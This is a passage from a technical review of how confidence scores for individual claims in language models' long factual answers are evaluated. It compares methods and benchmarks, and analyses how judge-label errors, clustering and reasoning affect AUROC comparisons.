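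With five answers, closeness was ahead of agreement by 0.043 on average. Breaking ties by adding the model's stated confidence to the agreement score cut this lead by about half, to 0.023, though stated confidence also adds information of its own. Sampling ten answers, which allows more distinct agreement scores, reduced the lead over plain agreement to 0.030. Bouchard and colleagues averaged entailment probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no verdicts, so their entailment scores probably had few ties for closeness to break.

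But ties can't fully explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues also counted yes-or-no verdicts from five answers. The choice of models is unlikely to explain it either. Jiang and colleagues found a lead of 0.056 on biographies for Llama 3 70B, while Fan and colleagues found leads of 0.003 and −0.004 for its successors, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The choice of claims is a more likely explanation. Jiang and colleagues merged duplicate claims, so a fact that appears in all five answers counts once, the same as a detail that appears in only one. This gives rare details, whose agreement scores tie most often, a larger share of the test set. Fan and colleagues scored 4,759 claims from 235 of GPT-4o's biographies and don't mention merging duplicates, so widely repeated facts probably count several times.

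The labels may matter too. Jiang and colleagues also tested Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where their checker wrongly rejected more true claims. There, the AUROCs of closeness and agreement differed by at most 0.01. Label errors unrelated to the scores would not explain this on their own. For Llama 3 with five answers, agreement's AUROC was 0.80 on biographies and 0.74 on Natural Questions. If such errors caused that entire fall, they would shrink closeness's lead from 0.056 to 0.044, but the measured lead was −0.001. Either the label errors hurt closeness in particular, or closeness has less of an advantage on this kind of question. No study has changed only one of the merging, the labels and the prompts, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

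### Why question-based scores do badly on small claims

Question-based scores performed worse than claim-response entailment, by 0.08 to 0.16, in Bouchard and colleagues' ten settings. Bouchard and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues, who introduced the question-based approach for long answers in 2024, got better results with it. Farquhar and colleagues divided the text into "factoids" that each contained several small claims.

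The earlier example "Katherine Ryan was an actor" shows why the size of a factoid matters. A question about her profession has several correct answers, and asking whether she was an actor reveals the answer. A factoid that lists all her professions avoids both problems.

The sentence results partly support this explanation. Question-based scores did better on sentences than on claims in seven of the ten settings, while entailment did worse in all ten. On sentences, entailment was at most 0.05 ahead. But Bouchard and colleagues asked two questions about each sentence and one about each claim. Bakman and colleagues found in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that averaging over five questions nearly always worked better than using one, so the extra question may have helped the question-based scores on sentences.

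Bouchard and colleagues' question-based scores have another weakness, unrelated to claim size, because they compare the model's replies with each other and not with the claim. Suppose a biography gives October 20 as the date of Marie Stopes's death, but the model replies "October 2" every time someone asks. The replies agree perfectly, so the false claim gets a high confidence score.

Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of adapting short-answer methods to claims. Treating the claim as a reply to the original prompt worked worst. Writing a specific question for the claim worked better, and having the model answer that question afresh worked best. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the lowest possible confidence, so this strategy would catch the wrong date.

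IUQ uses a similar check. It asks up to three questions about each claim and has the model estimate how far the replies contradict that claim and the ones before it. This estimate adjusts the ordinary agreement score. A contradiction also affects later claims, but its effect fades exponentially. The published formula multiplies agreement by contradiction to get uncertainty, which would make widely supported claims look less certain. Presumably one of the two terms should be inverted. Fan and colleagues also tested a score that uses only the uncertainty in the replies, which averaged 0.71 on biographies, compared with 0.83 for agreement and 0.86 for IUQ.

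Questions seem to help mainly when the replies are used to test the original claim. This conclusion is tentative because Bakman and colleagues did not test claim-response entailment, and neither they nor Fan and colleagues varied claim size.

### Which leads are larger than the likely errors

These test sets contain thousands of claims, but the claims are not independent samples. If a model knows little about a person, most of its claims about that person may be wrong, and one early mistake can lead to several more. A common approximation for clustered data is

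equivalent number of independent claims = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number per subject and *r* is the correlation between the labels of two claims about the same subject. If accuracy falls evenly from 80% for the most popular people to 16% for the rarest, as in the earlier example based on ChatGPT, popularity alone gives an *r* of about 0.2.

| Biography claims | Claims | People | Equivalent independent claims | Standard error of one AUROC |
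|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, typical setting | about 2,000 | 100 | 420 | 0.02 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, Llama 4 | 7,972 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o | 4,759 | about 50 | 240 | 0.03 |

The approximation is designed for averages and only a guide for AUROC. The difference between two methods' AUROCs on the same claims is more precise than either AUROC alone, because people who are difficult for one method are usually difficult for the other.

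Even so, differences below 0.01 between entailment and the graph methods are too small to interpret. IUQ's average lead of about 0.02 over the next-best method is borderline. IUQ scored higher than every other method in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But all the models answered the same prompts and GPT-4o graded all the claims, so the 12 results are far from independent.

Jiang and colleagues report that closeness has a statistically significant lead on their two main datasets. They drew many random resamples of the data, computed the AUROCs for each, and compared them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test treats the resamples as separate observations, so drawing more of them can make almost any difference look significant. A better check would resample people, keeping each person's claims together, and count how often the lead disappears. Closeness might well keep its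 lead under this check, since it leads for three models on two datasets.

Label errors are harder to allow for. As the previous section showed, wrong labels on 4% of claims can hide a true lead of 0.06 if the errors match one method's scores, and GPT-4o disagreed with Gemini on about a tenth of claims. Leads of 0.05 may therefore be real differences in the measured AUROC but still depend on the checker. The gap of about 0.2 between agreement and CCP is much less likely to be due to label errors. Both scores also tend to be low for obscure facts, so a checker that rejects such facts would probably raise the AUROC of both.

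### Rankings under different labels

The table lists the main rankings on biographies and the kinds of labels they are based on. It also uses results from Fadeeva and colleagues and from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*.

| Ranking on biographies | Lead in AUROC | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or entailment above stated confidence | 0.09 to 0.20 | Wikipedia with unverifiable claims dropped, Wikipedia with missing facts incorrect, and Wikipedia plus Google |
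| CCP above other token-probability methods | −0.01 to 0.11 | Human, FActScore, GPT-4 alone, and GPT-4o with Wikipedia |
| Agreement above CCP | 0.18 to 0.22 | GPT-4o with Wikipedia |
| Agreement or entailment above question-based scores | 0.06 to 0.16 in most cases, up to 0.21 | Gemini or GPT-4o with Wikipedia |
| Closeness above agreement or entailment | −0.02 to 0.06 | Three judges with Wikipedia, with inconsistent results |

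The advantage over stated confidence is the best supported, although it depends on the prompts and disappeared for the two largest models on WildHallucinations.

The widest range of labels supports CCP's lead over other token-probability methods, but that lead may not extend beyond biographies. In Fan and colleagues' LongFact results, CCP averaged 0.53 and plain perplexity 0.55. The multilingual evidence has a further problem, because the Russian claims used to check GPT-4's labels were probably not typical of the test set. Vashurin and colleagues had annotators check 275 claims from the Russian model, and GPT-4's labels were right for 89% of them. The annotators found 15.6% of those claims false, while GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of the Russian test set unsupported. An 11% error rate is too small to explain that difference.

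Scores were also lower outside biographies in every study that tested both biographies and other text, including Bakman and colleagues' tests with SAFE. The scores fell with both Wikipedia and web evidence, so facts missing from Wikipedia are unlikely to be the only cause.

By contrast, the two studies in which entailment outperforms question-based scores use similar labels. Bouchard and colleagues count facts missing from the article as incorrect, and Fan and colleagues may do the same, which could favour entailment for the reasons given in the previous section. Such labels could also explain part of entailment's lead of 0.03 to 0.09 over the contradiction-only version of claim-response scoring on single claims. Evaluating the same scores with separate labels for contradicted and missing claims would show how much of each lead remains.

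## Ways to obtain more reliable labels

Researchers can get better labels by adding more judges or people to clean up the labels of ordinary model answers, or by asking questions whose correct answers they already know. Cleaning up labels keeps the test close to real use but leaves some errors. Using known answers removes most or all of the errors, but the tests look less like the long factual text that people read.

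### Keeping only answers on which two models agree

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (*MUCH*, 2025) had two models label about 34,000 claims and discarded every answer in which the two disagreed on any claim. They took about 800 factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German from an earlier test set that pairs each question with a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Four small open models each answered every question twice.

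A simple program splits the answers into claims without using a language model. It starts a new claim at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "was" or "in", and treats several of these in a row as one boundary. For example, "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" becomes "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis". The program always gives the same result, and nobody has to match the claims back to tokens. It takes 0.2% of the time the models needed to write the answers, or 0.1% according to the version Dentan and colleagues published in 2026.

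However, many of these claims are fragments. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark only the wrong part as incorrect, here "was Clovis". "The first Carolingian king" then counts as correct, although it doesn't state anything. Like "Madonna is a person", such fragments can raise the AUROC of any method that gives them high confidence.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each claim independently, using the three passages of the Wikipedia page closest in meaning to the question. This cost about $50, while people would have needed about 100 hours. Dentan and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

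kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

| Labels compared | Claims | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, before filtering | 34,145 | 0.753 |
| Two people, before filtering | 511 | 0.797 |
| Two people, after filtering | 865 | 0.922 |
| The models' shared label and each person, after filtering | 865 | 0.821 and 0.848 |

About 30% of the claims in the average retained answer are incorrect. At that rate, a kappa of 0.753 means the two models disagreed on about 10% of claims, and a kappa of 0.922 means the two people disagreed on about 3%. The filter removes ambiguous claims.

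Discarding every answer that contains a disputed claim also removes many claims that nobody disputed. Dentan and colleagues kept 4,873 of 6,448 answers, but these contain only 60.8% of the claims, because longer answers are more likely to include a disputed claim. The paper reports an average of 5.30 claims for the ambiguous answers and 4.26 for the retained ones, but 5.30 is the average for all answers before filtering. The totals imply that the discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice as many as the retained ones.

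Keeping only answers where two judges agree on every claim would eliminate most biographies. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, answers averaged about 25 claims, and two judges agreed on about 92% of the claims they both graded. If disagreements were independent, only 12% of the answers would remain. Dropping just the disputed claims would remove about 8% of the test set. Both filters remove claims that are hard to judge and probably also hard for uncertainty methods, so they are likely to inflate AUROCs.

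The answers in MUCH average 24.5 tokens, or about one sentence, so MUCH tests claim-level scores but not on long text. The table shows how five token-based methods performed. SAR gives more weight to words that matter to the meaning of the sentence.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Extra time, as a share of writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22.4% |
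| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.732 | 0.582 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

CCP again beats the other token-based methods, this time on questions that don't ask for biographies. But its lead over token entropy is only 0.035, and computing it takes longer than generating the answer. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct claims, it flags 48% of incorrect ones. Dentan and colleagues left out methods that sample several answers because they think these take too much computation to be practical, so we can't use these results to confirm the much larger lead of claim-response entailment over CCP.

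They also published the model's scores for the 24 most likely tokens at each position, so other researchers can test new token-based methods on the same answers, claims and labels.

### Averaging over a panel of judges

A language-model judge may give a different verdict if the prompt changes, or even between runs with the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore use several judge models and prompts, compute a method's AUROC separately with each set of labels, and report the mean. On short-answer questions, using four judges halved the standard deviation of the measured AUROC, and using more than about ten made little further difference.

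This differs from letting the judges vote on each label. Suppose half the claims in a large test set are correct, a method has a true AUROC of 0.80, and each of five judges mislabels 10% of the claims. The table shows the expected results. The last row uses the earlier example of a method that ranks a fifth of the correct claims below every incorrect one.

| Claims that the judges mislabel | One judge | Mean of five AUROCs | AUROC after a majority vote |
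|---|---|---|---|
| Different random claims for each judge | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same random claims for every judge | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The correct claims that the method ranks lowest, for every judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong for less than 1% of claims, which brings the AUROC close to its true value. Averaging the five AUROCs doesn't correct any judge's errors, so the mean is still 0.74. But it removes most of the chance variation that comes from a researcher's choice of judge or prompt, and it prevents researchers from picking the judge that makes their own method look best.

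Neither procedure corrects an error that all the judges share. The standard deviation can be small even when such an error makes the ranking wrong, because Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate it by resampling judges from the same pool.

The human check by Dentan and colleagues suggests that shared errors are common. Their two models disagreed on about 10% of claims. If the models' errors were independent, each would be wrong on about 5% of claims, and both would be wrong on only 0.3%. But each person disagreed with the models' shared label on 6% to 8% of claims, at least twice as often as the two people disagreed with each other. (These percentages again assume that 30% of claims are incorrect.) Many of the remaining disagreements involved claims that the Wikipedia page didn't cover. The people could consult other pages, while both models saw the same three passages.

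Ielanskyi and colleagues found another weakness that judges share when they tested them on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with formal constraints that a program can check. Judges that compare a model's text with a reference text can wrongly reject text that satisfies the constraints but has nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked uncertainty methods at all like the program's exact labels did. They still consider their panel relatively robust on such tasks, but adding more judges with the same unsuitable prompt would not have helped.

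They did not test panels on claims from long factual answers, where each extra judge uses many tokens. Fan and colleagues needed almost 100,000 tokens per prompt, so a panel of four judges would need about 400,000. Sharing one set of search results could reduce the cost, but the judges would then all miss the same evidence. For example, if every judge sees only the Wikipedia page on Zamfir Arbore, they will all reject the claim that he worked for *Românul*. A panel for long answers should therefore vary the sources as well as the models, for instance by giving some judges Wikipedia and others web pages.

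### Having people recheck the rejected claims

People can also review only the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) did this in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for long answers to 76 questions, many of them technical. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". In a random sample of 100 claims from a small Llama model, about 90% of the "True" labels were right, but only about 40% of the other labels were.

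Six student volunteers then rechecked every claim labelled "False" or "Unverifiable". For the Llama model, they rechecked 359 of 1,782 claims, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. Each student spent about three hours rechecking. The automatic steps, including splitting the answers, cost about $100 per model.

The review is a good use of people's time. Before it, 90% of the accepted claims and 40% of the rejected ones had the right label. With those labels, the formula for score-independent errors gives a measured AUROC of 0.59 when the true value is 0.80. If the students made no mistakes, checking a fifth of the claims would raise the measured value to 0.77 and so recover most of the loss.

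However, nobody rechecked the 1,423 claims that the model had accepted. If 10% of those labels are wrong, about 140 errors remain, although the sample is so small that the number could be from about 50 to 240. Only about 103 claims had the label "False" after the review, so more false claims may be labelled "True" than "False".

These errors affect some metrics much more than others. They have little effect on AUROC if they are unrelated to the scores, because they are a small part of a large group of accepted claims. But they affect AUPRC and calibration, because the base rate of incorrect claims appears to be 6% and could be as high as 14%. The remaining errors may also be related to the scores. A false claim that a model with web search accepts is often repeated on many websites, and the model that wrote it was probably confident in it too. Methods based on that confidence would then look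 better than they are.

The human labels are not perfect either. Two annotators labelled the same 100 claims and agreed on 87% of them, but the kappa was only 0.552. Since most of the claims were true, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance.

### Correcting a score with a random human sample

If people check a random sample that includes accepted claims, researchers can estimate both error rates and use them to correct the AUROC. The correction reverses the formula for score-independent errors:

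corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (a + b − 1),

where *a* and *b* are again the shares of "correct" and "incorrect" labels that are right.

For example, a checker labels 800 claims "correct" and 200 "incorrect". People recheck 100 random claims from each group and find that 95 of the "correct" labels and 70 of the "incorrect" labels are right, so *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.70. A measured AUROC of 0.67 then becomes 0.5 + 0.17 ÷ 0.65 = 0.76. Because the rechecked sample is fairly small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.81, and it would be wider if it included the sampling error in the measured AUROC. If *a* + *b* were close to 1, the formula would divide by a number near zero and the result would be almost useless.

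This correction can't change the ranking of methods, because it multiplies the differences between their AUROCs by the same factor. It also fails when label errors depend on the scores. In the earlier example with 100 rare truths, it gives Method B its true AUROC of 0.75 but changes Method A's from 0.75 to 0.88, when the true value is 0.72. The failure is even clearer with FActScore's error rates on the 100 human-labelled biography claims from the 2024 study that introduced CCP. With those rates, the correction raises CCP's measured AUROC of 0.74 to slightly more than 1, which is impossible.

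A better correction uses the confidence scores of the claims in the human-labelled sample. Researchers compute a method's AUROC on the sample with human labels and again with automatic labels, then add the difference (human minus automatic) to its AUROC on the full test set. If the checker's errors favour a particular method, the correction tends to lower that method's AUROC more, or raise it less, than the others'.

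The table applies this to the same 2024 data:

| Method | Full set, automatic labels | Change from automatic to human labels on the sample | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | +0.04 | 0.70 |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model if the claim is true | 0.61 | +0.03 | 0.64 |
| Multiplying token probabilities | 0.60 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | +0.01 | 0.59 |

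CCP still ranks first, but 100 claims are too few for a precise correction. Each change could easily be off by several hundredths, which is as large as the changes themselves. Four times as many claims would halve the uncertainty. The sample should also come from many different answers, since errors within one answer are often related.

The time annotators need depends on the claims. Dentan and colleagues' annotators labelled about 350 fragments an hour, with the relevant Wikipedia page already at hand. Fadeeva and colleagues report that rechecking 599 claims for two models took about 18 hours in total, which suggests roughly 33 an hour. At that rate, 400 claims would take about 12 hours.

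Neither correction can fix mistakes in the human labels. For example, annotators who can look only at Wikipedia may reject the same true claims that the checker rejected, and the correction would then treat those labels as right.

### Long answers about known facts

Researchers can avoid searching for evidence by choosing the facts before the model writes its answer. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,932 prompts about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each prompt asks for a paragraph that covers specific details. For the film *V for Vendetta*, these are the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The correct answers come from Wikidata.

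GPT-4o still has to find each detail in the paragraph and compare it with the correct answer. This is much easier than checking an open-ended claim, and it costs $0.46 per 100 answers. Humans checked 100 samples and found that 5% of the labels for long answers were wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%, which is lower than the estimated 14% to 24% for FActScore on biographies written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

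Some label errors come from the reference answers. For *V for Vendetta*, they list only one distribution format, "video on demand", and one award, a Saturn Award for Best Actress. If a model mentions a DVD release or a different award, GPT-4o has to decide whether that contradicts the list. GPT-4o is also instructed to mark a detail wrong if the paragraph never mentions it. Researchers grading confidence scores would need to remove these omissions, because there is no claim to score.

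Yang and colleagues designed the test for uncertainty expressed in words, such as "I am not sure", so they don't report AUROCs. They asked ten models to say when they were unsure. They also asked each model about each detail separately five times, and counted the detail as unknown to the model if no reply was correct. In their paragraphs, the models expressed doubt about at most 6% of these unknown details.

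Yang and colleagues suggest also using the benchmark's labels to grade numerical scores. There would be plenty of errors to detect, since 23% to 51% of the details that models stated without hedging were wrong. But the test would cover only the requested details, and only subjects with entries in Wikidata. If a model invented other facts in the same paragraph, the result would not change.

### Tasks with one exact answer

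Amit and colleagues remove the judge altogether. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks for which a program can generate unlimited new examples and calculate the only correct answer:

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Predict the output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Work out which variables are true or false | 400 | 8,410 |
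| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Multiply every entry of one matrix by every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | Replace each letter with its complement, such as A with T | 300 | 28,972 |
| Words collection | List all words of one kind, such as colours, in the order they appear in a text | 300 | 6,000 |

A unit is the smallest part that can be right or wrong by itself, such as one number in a matrix. The model marks where its final answer begins and ends, and a program compares each unit with the correct unit in the same position. Each task counts equally in the overall results, whatever its size. The matrix products are short, averaging fewer than three numbers, while the DNA answers average 97 letters.

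The labels are exact, but a word counts as correct only if it is in the right position. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and a model omits the first word, writing "blue red green", all three words count as incorrect, although the correct list contains them in that order. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two lists to allow for omissions, which raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct value in the wrong place can be as harmful as a wrong value.

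The experiments covered more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores came from token probabilities or from asking the model how confident it was. Token probabilities worked better, but they were still weak at identifying individual wrong units and did better on whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. The gap between units and lines was small for DNA translation and much larger for words collection, possibly because one omitted word can make many later ones count as wrong.

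Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite for prose, where AUROC was higher for claims than for sentences. The two studies used different kinds of confidence scores, and less reliable sentence labels probably caused some of the gap between claims and sentences in prose. Still, smaller units do not consistently make errors easier or harder to detect.

With exact answers, researchers can also test how one error affects the next. On the DNA task, Amit and colleagues changed earlier letters in a model's answer and had it regenerate a later letter. Adding errors reduced accuracy by more than correcting errors improved it. A similar experiment with biographies would be harder, because changing one fact can change which later statements are true.

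### The effect of reasoning

Models that reason before they answer were more accurate and better calibrated on SALT, but their confidence scores were worse at ranking correct units above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of similar models with and without reasoning training, and also tested ordinary models prompted to think step by step.

The size of this effect is unclear. The main text reports a 23.3% drop in AUROC, while an appendix gives median drops of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts and 11.6% for the combination. A 5% drop would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.67, while a 23.3% drop would lower it to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

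One possible explanation is that a reasoning model works out its answer before it writes the final version, and can then copy the result with high probability whether it is right or wrong. The scores in this study use only the tokens of the final answer, so they would miss any doubt during the reasoning. If this explanation is correct, methods that repeat the whole process and compare the answers might be less affected. Amit and colleagues did not test such methods.

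Reasoning models' better calibration seems to come entirely from their higher accuracy. Amit and colleagues found no significant difference in ECE between reasoning models and other models after adjusting for accuracy.

### Whether the rankings apply to factual prose

Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence scores that work best on SALT also work best on AIME, a mathematics competition in which each answer is a single number, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They compared the rankings of the confidence scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

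With whole lines on SALT, the correlation with AIME was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. It was weaker for single units, and the paper describes the agreement with MMLU-Pro as weak. The results also depended on the method used to convert raw scores into probabilities. The comparison included only eight scores based on token probabilities, and two of these, perplexity and its logarithm, always rank claims in the same order.

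By contrast, the models' accuracy on SALT correlated at 0.84 with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro. SALT is therefore good for predicting which language model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro, but it is a poor basis for choosing a confidence score.

Neither comparison involves factual prose. MMLU-Pro, the one with weak agreement, is probably closer to it because many of its questions depend on remembered knowledge. Models make mistakes on SALT because they miscalculate or lose their place, while a wrong date in a biography usually means that the model doesn't know it. Another reason for caution is that Ielanskyi and colleagues found no uncertainty method that was best across question answering, code and constrained writing.

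SALT is also unsuitable for testing some of the methods that do well on biographies. CCP is useful because it ignores uncertainty about wording, but each SALT task allows only one wording. Claim-response entailment compares the meaning of sentences, which makes little sense for a number in a matrix.

SALT's finding that multiplying token probabilities ranked units better than averaging them does seem to hold more widely. Dentan and colleagues also got their best results by multiplying, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that adjusting for length made scores worse in almost every setting. On the 100 human-labelled biography claims, multiplying also did better than perplexity, which adjusts for length, but only by a tiny amount.

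However, token probabilities did not keep their advantage on those biography claims, where multiplying the probabilities worked about as well as asking the model whether each claim was true.

Exact tasks may be more useful for testing the remedies. Researchers could add wrong labels to SALT on purpose, some at random and some only on units with low confidence, and see whether a panel of judges or a human sample recovers the true AUROC. Biographies don't allow this test because nobody knows the true label of every claim.
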